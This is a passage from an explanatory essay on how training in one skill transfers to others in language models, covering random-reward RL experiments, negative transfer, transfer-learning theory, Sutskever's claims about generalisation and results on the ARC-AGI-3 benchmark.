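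RL with random rewards is the nearest thing to a placebo. The model attempts problems as usual, but the system scores its answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Scoring answers correctly rather than at random therefore added 7.7 points for this model on this test.

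Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, and sometimes made them worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the difference:

- The learning rule limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. This may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
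- Qwen was simply better at mathematics to begin with, and stronger models have more for training to bring out.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the second explanation and adds another, about formatting. Putting the questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score, and much of the apparent gain from RL only recovered this loss. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that random and other uninformative rewards barely changed the same Qwen model's score on a test it showed no sign of having memorised. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports the third explanation, arguing that a model can be good at a task without having seen the test. It identifies puzzle sets on which both Qwen and Llama were strong with no sign of contamination.

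*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid testing on memorised ones. It compared correct and random rewards on snapshots of one OLMo-2 model from different stages of its training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones did little. After the model began a further stage of training on more carefully chosen text, some runs with random rewards also reached high scores.

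In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with meaningless strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, which left very little to transfer. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

These results come from the best runs, and choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, so averages are a fairer guide. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. In another set, the average gain was 13.7 points. Random rewards can therefore bring out some ability, but much less reliably than the best runs suggest.

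Another way to detect elicitation is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. On the AIME, Cheng and colleagues found that their untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one when both had 64 attempts. Training had made success more frequent without widening the range of problems the model could solve. On logic-grid puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, models trained directly on such puzzles solved some that the untrained models could not. The method is imperfect because the results change with the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

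Elicitation can still spare a model some failures. The copy trained on knights and knaves got better at mathematics without making any wrong attempts at mathematics problems during that training. But step 5 of juggins's argument needs success at an unpractised task, and the model had already practised mathematics in pretraining. Logic and puzzles are a fairer test because the model had probably seen less of them. On these, training on other domains achieved only about a tenth as much as direct practice.

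### Learning from one's own attempts

The training method also affects transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Gains carried over more consistently in models trained with RL than in models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

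Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned through RL, and another learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning. The table gives average scores on four tests of each type.

| Type of test | Before training | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
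| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies learned a similar amount of mathematics, but fine-tuning more than halved the average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The score for recognising false statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, so low that the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

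The gains in other reasoning come mostly from one planning test, where both copies rose from 10.7% to more than 65%. Without that test, the average gains are much smaller, at 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for fine-tuning.

A likely reason for the difference is that RL strengthens some of the model's own attempts, while imitation pulls the model towards another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's word-by-word probabilities much less than imitation did. The shift in the model's internal activity explains less. On tests that need little reasoning, this shift was 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after imitation, yet scores rose after RL and collapsed after imitation.

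Fine-tuning sometimes does less damage. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, fine-tuned six models on 1,706 solved programming problems, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. All six models improved at answering questions in subjects from school science to law and finance, with average scores rising by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Four models improved at mathematics. Only three improved at coding, the skill they were trained on, and one model's coding score fell by 6.5 points.

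Yu and colleagues also sorted the programming problems into ten kinds by the type of computation in the solution. For Llama 3.1, training on problems that mainly involved carrying out a set of instructions raised the score on medium-difficulty mathematics by 7.6 points. Problems in dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems, lowered it by 2.9 points. For Llama 3.2, the instruction problems lowered the score by 1.9 points and the dynamic programming problems raised it by 1.9. They ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, whether coding helps mathematics may depend on the kind of code, the kind of mathematics and the model.

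### When practice does damage

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found one of the largest cases of negative transfer. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on the game rose from 1% to 77%, but its average on two sets of short programming exercises fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Training on more varied mathematics problems lowered the programming average only to 60.6%.

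The model may still know how to program. When Li and colleagues repeated the CountDown training on a version that Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions, it lost only 2.3 points at programming. A copy of the original model trained on code did worse at other tasks, and it often gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Some negative transfer, like some positive transfer, is therefore a change in how the model answers rather than in what it can work out.

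The same caution applies to the finding that training on mathematics helps with puzzles. The original model's puzzle average rose from 9% to 24% after training on the varied mathematics problems, but most of that rise came from a logic-grid test on which it started at 0.3%. The version that already followed instructions scored 31.5% on that test before any of this training, and training on mathematics slightly lowered its score. That version did improve on knights-and-knaves puzzles, from 10% to 25%, so some of the benefit may be real transfer.

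Training on harder problems can also narrow what a model does well. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on short programming exercises. The programming score collapsed partway through training, after about 100 steps.

The order of training also matters. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Training it on mathematics afterwards lowered that score to 25.4%, while training on mathematics before science gave a slightly higher score of 40.8%. Earlier training can also hinder later learning. A model trained on science and then logic scored 7.6 points lower on logic than one trained on logic alone.

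Mixing the domains prevents much of this damage. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% on logic, while one trained on all three together scored 95.4%. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six of their domains at once did about as well in each as the specialists, and sometimes better. Its training data included the same 3,000 questions per domain that the specialists trained on, so it still practised every skill directly.

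### What two skills might share

In the one-weight network from earlier, training on one skill can help or harm another, depending on where the weight starts. Suppose skill A needs the weight to be 3 and skill B needs it to be 4. If the weight starts at 1, training on A moves it to 3, which also improves B. If it starts at 4 because the network has already learned B, the same training makes B worse. Real models have billions of weights, but this may partly explain why an unprepared model gains from almost any training, while a model that has just learned science loses some of that skill when it is trained on mathematics.

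In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared parts inside real models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning a model on 817 mathematics problems mainly affected a small set of features, and the 100 that changed most accounted for a quarter of the total change. Switching off the most affected features quickly lowered the model's mathematics scores, while switching off random ones had little effect.

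They then estimated, before fine-tuning, how strongly the features it would change were involved in other subjects. These estimates predicted the change in each subject's score, with a correlation above 0.7. Shared features therefore help to predict which skills practice will affect.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, identified the parts of four small models that mattered most for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating. Fine-tuning on one task did not improve a different kind of task merely because both relied on the same parts, and where the overlap was large, it could even worsen performance on the other task. Shared elements, like those in Thomson's theory of human abilities, help transfer only if practice changes them in a way that suits both tasks.

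Skills may also share procedures, such as logging in to an app or finding the right file. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models on office tasks, data analysis and jobs across several simulated apps. The models wrote notes on their work and could consult them on later tasks. Notes on whole tasks lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points, while notes on individual subtasks raised it by 1.9. A record of a whole task includes many details that don't apply to the next one. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, but the models stored the procedures as text and their weights didn't change.

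A third possibility is that models combine skills they already have. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the top speed of a block on a spring. The solver has to recall a law of physics, simulate the motion, calculate the speed and check the result. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and errors are independent, the solver gets the whole problem right 66% of the time. Practice that raises calculation to 99% lifts this to 72%, and would help with any other problem that involves calculation. But if the same practice lowers checking to 80%, the success rate on the whole problem falls to 64%.

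Bai and colleagues found changes of this kind when they measured these four skills and a fifth, the ability to list all the possible cases. The five skills stayed fairly balanced after RL, while fine-tuning improved some and left others weaker than before. The tests measured each skill separately, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models combine the skills on a new task.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

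The most capable models have had much broader training than those in these experiments, and researchers disagree about how well they generalise. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever was trying to explain why models did well on difficult benchmarks but made basic mistakes. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that companies designed their RL training with benchmarks in mind, and that the resulting skill didn't transfer far beyond those benchmarks.

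Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he thinks models resemble the first.

The comparison is of limited use because it involves two different people. The second student did well after 100 hours, so she was probably more able to begin with, and that ability, rather than less practice, would explain her better career. To find out what the extra 9,900 hours do, we would have to compare two copies of the same student. The experiments on models do roughly that, and they give Sutskever some support. The model that drilled CountDown became excellent at it and much worse at programming exercises, at least as the tests scored them.

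Patel asked what the second student had been doing before her 100 hours. He suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever replied that the second student simply has the "it" factor. He also pointed out that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply.

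Some of what looks like an "it" factor can come from earlier training. Mao and colleagues compared two snapshots of OLMo-2 that had the same design and number of weights and differed only in how much training they had already had. Both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems, but after the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The first scores gave no sign of this large difference in how much the snapshots could learn next, just as ordinary tests gave no sign of it in the pupils who had tried to invent their own statistics.

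The studies of working-memory training found that people don't transfer much from narrow drills either. If people do generalise better than models, the advantage is probably that they need little practice to learn a new skill. Sutskever's best examples are of such quick learning. He accepts that evolution partly explains why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, because it has prepared people to see and move. But evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming, so he concludes that people must have a better general way of learning.

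Another reply is that models need wider practice rather than a new way of learning. Patel considered adding more kinds of RL training, but wondered whether a method that learns more from each would be better. In a limited test, Cheng and colleagues compared models trained on all six domains with models trained mainly on mathematics, using two benchmarks that neither group had been trained on. At 32 billion weights, the broadly trained model scored 34% on a mixed set of tasks, while two models trained mainly on mathematics scored 28% and 29%. On following instructions, it scored about the same as one of them and much higher than the other. At 7 billion weights, broad training gave no consistent advantage. Broad practice may therefore help more in larger models, but two benchmarks are not enough to establish this.

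More recently, Feng and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, on a difficult set of jobs across simulated apps. It completed 68% of them without any notes, while the open models they tested completed between 0% and 27%. Notes on subtasks, written as reusable code, raised its success rate to 78%, so it could carry procedures from one job to another in that form. But notes on whole tasks lowered its success rate to between 52% and 58%.

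Gemini's result counts against the view that such a model is useful only on the exact tasks it was trained on. It doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, because outsiders don't know how much Google had trained the model on similar jobs, and the study didn't include people. Tests built around unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, more directly compare how people and models learn. Sutskever's claim was also about the models of late 2025 and may be less true of later ones.

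### From small models to large ones

Most experiments in which researchers trained one skill and tested another used open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, often from the Qwen families. The choice of family can affect the results. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same kinds of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 gained 9.7 points on an outside mathematics benchmark, while Llama 3.2 gained 1.1, which is small enough to be chance.

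Size alone doesn't seem to produce wide transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same number of problems, and the gains carried over to mathematics tests outside the training data. But programming and science improved only slightly, and the larger models got worse at logic-grid puzzles. Cheng and colleagues also found much the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion weights.

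How much training the model has already had probably matters more. On MATH-500, the varied mathematics training used by Li, Pan and colleagues raised the original Qwen2.5 model's score by 19.6 points, but raised the version already trained to follow instructions by only 3.6. That version also lost much less of its programming ability after training on CountDown. A frontier model has had far more of this kind of preparation, so its easy gains and sudden collapses should both be smaller than those in the small-model experiments.

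The finding most likely to hold for frontier models is that transfer depends on what the model has already practised. The big gains from unrelated training were in subjects that pretraining had covered well, and a frontier model's training covers many more subjects. So it may succeed at many tasks its developers never specifically trained it on, but still need direct practice at a new kind of task. A company could test this by leaving one domain out of a model's RL training and comparing that model with a copy trained on every domain. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the copies or a list of what the model has practised.

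## Counting the failures that earlier learning saves

Measuring how much easier one skill makes another to learn requires counting failures. The usual tool is a learning curve, which plots success rate against the number of attempts. The gap between a beginner's curve and the curve of someone who already has related skills is the benefit of the earlier learning, provided that the two learners are otherwise alike.

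### Two learners at the organ

For the pianist who moves to the organ, an attempt could count as a success if she plays a short pedal exercise without a wrong note. Her success rate could start higher than a beginner's, rise faster with practice, or level off at a higher value.

Suppose the beginner fails 90% of the time at first, and each attempt removes 2% of whatever failure rate remains. He reaches 90% reliability after 109 attempts. When his failure rate is *f*, the next attempt adds *f* failures on average and lowers the rate by 0.02*f*, so each failure goes with a fall of 0.02. His failures on the way from a 90% failure rate to a 10% one therefore number about

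(0.9 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 40

The same sum works for learners with a head start:

| Learner | Failure rate at first | Share removed per attempt | Attempts to 90% reliability | Failures on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90% | 2% | 109 | 40 |
| Better first attempt | 50% | 2% | 80 | 20 |
| Faster improvement | 90% | 5% | 43 | 16 |
| Both | 50% | 5% | 32 | 8 |

On a test of first attempts, the second learner would have a 40-point lead and the third would have none, although the third avoids more failures. The two benefits also overlap, saving 20 and 24 failures separately but only 32 together.

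A higher final level matters most over the long run. If the beginner levels off at 85%, he never becomes 90% reliable and fails about 150 times in every thousand further attempts, while a pianist who levels off at 95% fails about 50 times.

None of these figures includes the wrong notes the pianist played while learning the piano. If there were thousands, avoiding 32 on the organ doesn't make up for them, though the total avoided might if the piano also helped with many other instruments. Earlier learning is most useful when its failures do much less harm than the ones it prevents.

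### What a million old examples are worth

Experiments that train an AI model on one domain and test it on another mostly report scores after a fixed amount of training, so they don't show how many failures the earlier learning saved. Learning theorists instead study how many examples of a new task can be replaced by examples of old ones.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied learners that sort items into two classes. The learner has examples with answers from a practised task, called the source, and perhaps some from a new one, called the target. A number ρ (the Greek letter rho), the transfer exponent, measures how poorly the source matches the target. It is the smallest number for which every rule the learner might adopt satisfies

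(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ *C* × (excess error on the source)

Excess error is how much more often a rule is wrong than the best available rule, and *C* is a constant. If ρ is 1, a rule that is nearly perfect on the source is also nearly perfect on the target, but if ρ is 2, a rule that is wrong on one source item in 10,000 may be wrong on one target item in 100.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a postal clerk has to learn the weight at which parcels become more expensive to send. At the new post office, parcels of all weights are equally common. At the old one, parcels were rare near the cut-off, and rarer the closer they were to it. If the clerk's guess is off by a thousandth of the range of weights, he misprices about one parcel in a thousand at the new office, but only about one in a million at the old one. To place the cut-off that accurately, he would therefore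 need about a thousand parcels at the new office, but about a million at the old one.

In general, *n* source examples are worth about *n*^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source examples are worth about a million target examples if ρ is 1, a thousand if ρ is 2 and a hundred if ρ is 3. These figures are orders of magnitude, since the calculation leaves out constants and the complexity of the rules.

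This simple version holds only when the two tasks are equally noisy. Noise here means that the right answer for an item is partly a matter of chance, which makes good rules harder to tell from slightly worse ones. The full exponent is

(2 − β of the target) / ((2 − β of the source) × ρ)

where β runs from 0 for the noisiest tasks to 1 for the cleanest. It makes a large difference to what a million source examples are worth:

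| ρ | Equally noisy | Clean source, very noisy target | Very noisy source, clean target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |

The middle column supports learning in a laboratory before going out into the world. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) notes that source examples can be worth more than target examples even when both are equally noisy. This happens when ρ is below 1, for instance because the source contains more borderline cases. A clerk would learn a cut-off faster from parcels close to it than from an ordinary day's post.

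ρ depends on the direction of transfer, unlike a correlation. A clerk who moves from the new office to the old one has an easier time, because he has already seen many parcels near the cut-off.

All of this assumes that the best rule for the source is also the best for the target. If the new office uses a different cut-off, a clerk who relies on the old one will keep mispricing parcels that fall between the two, however many old parcels he has seen. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the source's best rule then adds its own error on the target, which only target examples can remove.

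They also found that, in the worst case, combining the two sets of examples is hardly better than using only the more informative one. If a million source examples are as informative as a thousand target examples, the first hundred target examples improve the guarantee very little. A later paper, *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024), identifies pairs of tasks for which the two sets complement each other, so that learning from both is much faster than learning from either alone.

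### From examples to failures

As the required error rate falls, it takes more source examples to replace each target example. With clean data and ρ = 2, reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 100 target examples or 10,000 source examples, so one target example replaces 100 source examples. Reaching 0.1% takes about 1,000 target examples or a million source examples, so one target example replaces 1,000. To fail only once in a billion times, a learner would need about a billion target examples or a billion billion source examples.

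But a learner gets many examples right, so a head start saves fewer failures than examples. On clean data, the failure rate after *n* examples is roughly 1/*n*. A fresh learner then fails about 7.5 times in its first thousand attempts, while one that starts with the equivalent of a thousand examples fails about 0.7 times, so the head start saves only about seven failures. On very noisy data, some failures are unavoidable, and the rate of avoidable ones falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√*n*. The same head start then cuts avoidable failures from about 62 to 26, saving about 36. Earlier learning saves more failures on noisy data because the new task is slower to learn.

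These results don't give the value of ρ for the piano and the organ, or for mathematics and programming. They also concern single yes-or-no answers, whereas many skills consist of long series of actions in which one mistake affects the next.

### Why the earlier tasks have to vary

A learner that has trained on several related tasks can pick up something they all use. Baxter proved in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) that a representation that works well for enough related tasks will probably work for new ones of the same kind. His example in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* is handwriting. Recognising an A and recognising a B are separate tasks, but the same first stage of processing can help with both, and with a letter the learner hasn't yet met.

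Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, worked out how many examples this takes. The learner first turns raw input into a set of features shared by all the tasks, which is called a representation, and then learns a small task-specific rule on top. The examples needed for *t* earlier tasks grow with

complexity of the representation + *t* × complexity of one task-specific rule

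Once the learner has an accurate representation, a new task needs only enough examples for its own small rule.

Suppose each item has 1,000 measurements, only ten combinations of them matter, and each task gives those ten its own weights. A task learned alone has 1,000 unknown weights and takes about 1,000 examples. The shared representation has 10,000 unknowns (1,000 for each combination) and each task adds ten more, so 500 tasks learned together take about 10,000 + 500 × 10 = 15,000 examples, or 30 each. Once the representation is learned, the next task takes about ten examples, some 99% fewer than it would alone.

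The proof requires the earlier tasks to be diverse. If all 500 tasks in the example used the same four combinations, the learner would not need to learn the other six. It could become excellent at all 500 and still start almost from nothing on a task that needed one of those six. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Unlimited practice on a few source tasks can bring the error on those tasks to zero without helping much on a new one. In its experiments, a fairly small number of source tasks was enough for transfer, which worked better when the new task was close to the source tasks.

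This is a more precise version of Sutskever's worry about the student who practises only competitive programming. Spending ten thousand hours on one kind of problem may teach the student less that they can reuse than spending a hundred hours on each of a hundred kinds.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much new data earlier training can replace. They took a network trained on a large body of text, trained it further on a smaller set of new data and recorded its prediction error. Then they worked out how much of the new data a network of the same size would need to reach that error from scratch. The difference between the two amounts of new data is called the effective data transferred. If a pretrained network needs 10 million words of the new material and an untrained one needs 110 million, the earlier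 training replaced 100 million words.

When the new data was scarce, a simple formula described the results well:

effective data transferred = *k* × (amount of new data)^α × (number of weights)^β

Here *k*, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β is unrelated to the measure of noise above. Larger networks therefore transferred more. Hernandez and colleagues thought that the exponents reflected how general the network was and how close the old data was to the new, where closeness depends on the direction of transfer, as it does for ρ.

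Later work has looked at how much more pretraining would help. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different formula to a language model with 2.8 billion weights:

error = (*A* × *p*^(−α) + *G*) × *f*^(−β) + *E*

The amount of pretraining is *p*, the amount of new data is *f*, and *E* is the error that no amount of training can remove. The important term is *G*, the transfer gap. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but does not change *G*. If the first term is 0.9 and *G* is 0.1, unlimited pretraining would cut their sum by 90%. If the values were reversed, it would cut the sum by only 10%, and the developer would do better to collect data on the new task. According to the paper, other formulas might predict the results better.

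For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data affected later tasks most, followed by model size and then the amount of new data. That fits a small transfer gap, as one might expect when the old and new tasks both involve recognising things in pictures.

These studies provide a unit for measuring transfer, but they measure average prediction error. A small reduction in that error might make a model much more likely to finish a long job, or no more likely at all.

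### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By his definition, a learner is more intelligent if it gains more skill from less experience over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how different the new tasks are from the old. In the organ example, all four learners end up 90% reliable, so they would rank equal on a test taken at that point. Comparing their intelligence by Chollet's definition would require knowing how much practice each one needed and what each had learned beforehand.

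A high score achieved through practice therefore shows skill, but is little evidence of intelligence in this sense. Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles mentioned earlier. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with only 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public test puzzles. That is impressive for a small specialised system, but it isn't evidence that the network would learn anything else quickly.

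The difficulty is deciding what to count as experience. The same problem arose when Patel and Sutskever compared a model's pretraining with what evolution gives a person. If we count only practice during the test, we leave out pretraining, but if we count all experience, most models look very inefficient.

### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system learns. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these do or what counts as winning. In a typical game, the player might have to work out which shape it controls, which marks are switches and what the switches open. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

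The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to make the games unfamiliar. They avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblances to existing games, and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score compares a system's actions with those of people playing for the first time. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the median person who completed it, and the basic formula is

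score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game a system that completes only the first three can score at most 40%.

This is close to the count in the organ example, with two differences. First, some actions beyond the minimum are useful experiments rather than failures. Second, only moves in the game count, so a model can test a plan in its reasoning, or in a program it has written, and discard it without lowering its score.

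An ordinary person would score well below 100%, because the human baseline for a level leaves out those who never completed it. OpenAI estimates the average at 48% on the public games. Every game is solvable by people in the sense that at least two players, usually out of about ten, finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, while only two of 14 finished another.

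### From half a per cent to nearly full marks

At release, the best model on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it can remember).

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching to the provider's harness helped far more than extra reasoning did. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness, well above its best result with the standard one.

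An earlier experiment shows why memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

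People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with a person. It should not be compared with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the official test, although TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports did this. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

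With the provider's harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate test that allowed it to write code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for fighting guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

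Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people no longer looks right for this kind of game, at least if we count only what happens during the test. But Astra used far more computing than a brain does. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. Astra used computing in place of experience, which is a good exchange wherever computing is cheap and mistakes do a lot of harm.

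*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a later score of 16.53 in the ARC Prize competition, where the winner of the first round scored 1.21. Systems in the competition play a separate hidden set of games on a single graphics processor without internet access. Banwait's system adds software, written for the benchmark, that describes the objects on the grid to a freely available model. On 23 games he had set aside while building it, the software recovered the layout perfectly, but its guesses from a single picture about what an object was for were right only 6% to 50% of the time. The system therefore tests each guess with one action, so little is lost when a guess is wrong.

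### Whether the games were new to the model

Astra's result is evidence of generalisation only if Astra had not practised such games. The 55 games in its official test are not public, so it can't have memorised solutions to them from the internet. A high score on the 25 public games would not rule out memorisation. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that gets full marks on all of them by replaying people's moves.

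Even when the test games are hidden, a developer could generate thousands of imitations and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its earlier benchmarks. The puzzles in those benchmarks store colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data, because its reasoning correctly treated 3 as green although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name.

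The designers responded by making the hidden games harder than the public ones, with different mechanics. There is some evidence that such differences affect how well skill carries over to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one.

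The hidden games still share a format with the public ones, including the grid, the controls, the rising levels and the absence of instructions. Developers had months to train on that format between the release and Astra's test. Outsiders don't know how much of this training OpenAI did, if any, so they can't tell whether Astra learned each game quickly because it is good at learning or because it had already learned how games of this type tend to work. Both would be transfer, but the second is nearer transfer and would help less with other tasks.

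The developer could find out by running the comparison suggested earlier, in which one copy of the model is trained without such games. Once the model is finished, outsiders can best check by inventing a new kind of task, with different controls and a different way of winning, and counting the model's actions from the first move.

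## What an imperfect correlation leaves uncertain

Until someone tests a model on an entirely new kind of task, its scores on other tasks are the main evidence of how it will do. A correlation below 1 limits how accurately those scores can predict its performance. We can calculate this limit by assuming that the model is an ordinary member of the group in which researchers measured the correlation, and then consider what changes if it isn't.

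### Four standard deviations above average

Suppose two skills, A and B, follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, a learner's level on B is

B = *r* × A + √(1 − *r*²) × remainder

The remainder is everything that affects B and is unrelated to A. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. We should therefore expect a learner at level *a* on A to be at level *ra* on B, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) around that level.

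Take a learner at level 4 on A, which only about one in 30,000 reach, and a task that requires level 3 on B:

| Correlation | Expected level on B | Spread | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.31 | 99.5% |

A randomly chosen learner has a chance of about 0.1%, so knowing the level on A helps a lot even when the correlation is 0.55. But the spread shrinks slowly as the correlation rises, and falls to 0.1 standard deviations only when the correlation reaches 0.995.

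The spread in B is the same at every level of A, so a learner who is good enough at A is very unlikely to fall short on B. With a correlation of 0.8, a learner at level 6.1 on A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling short of level 3 on B, and a learner at about 8.2 has a one-in-a-billion chance.

In juggins's argument, however, there is always a harder task. Suppose we double both numbers, so that a learner at level 8 on A meets a task that requires level 6 on B. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of success rises from 63% to 75%. At 0.55, it falls from 17% to 3%. Getting better at A keeps helping with harder and harder B tasks only if the level they require stays below *r* times the learner's level on A. If the required level stays above that, the chance of success shrinks towards zero as both numbers grow.

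### The fastest serve and the best player

The same arithmetic explains why the people who are best at one skill are usually not the best at a correlated one. Greg Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives the example of tennis, where a fast serve helps a player win, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the very best of their time.

One possible reason is that too much of a good thing does harm, for instance if players who concentrate on their serve neglect everything else. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but that they can't fully explain such a widespread pattern. His more general explanation is that far more people are just below the top than at it.

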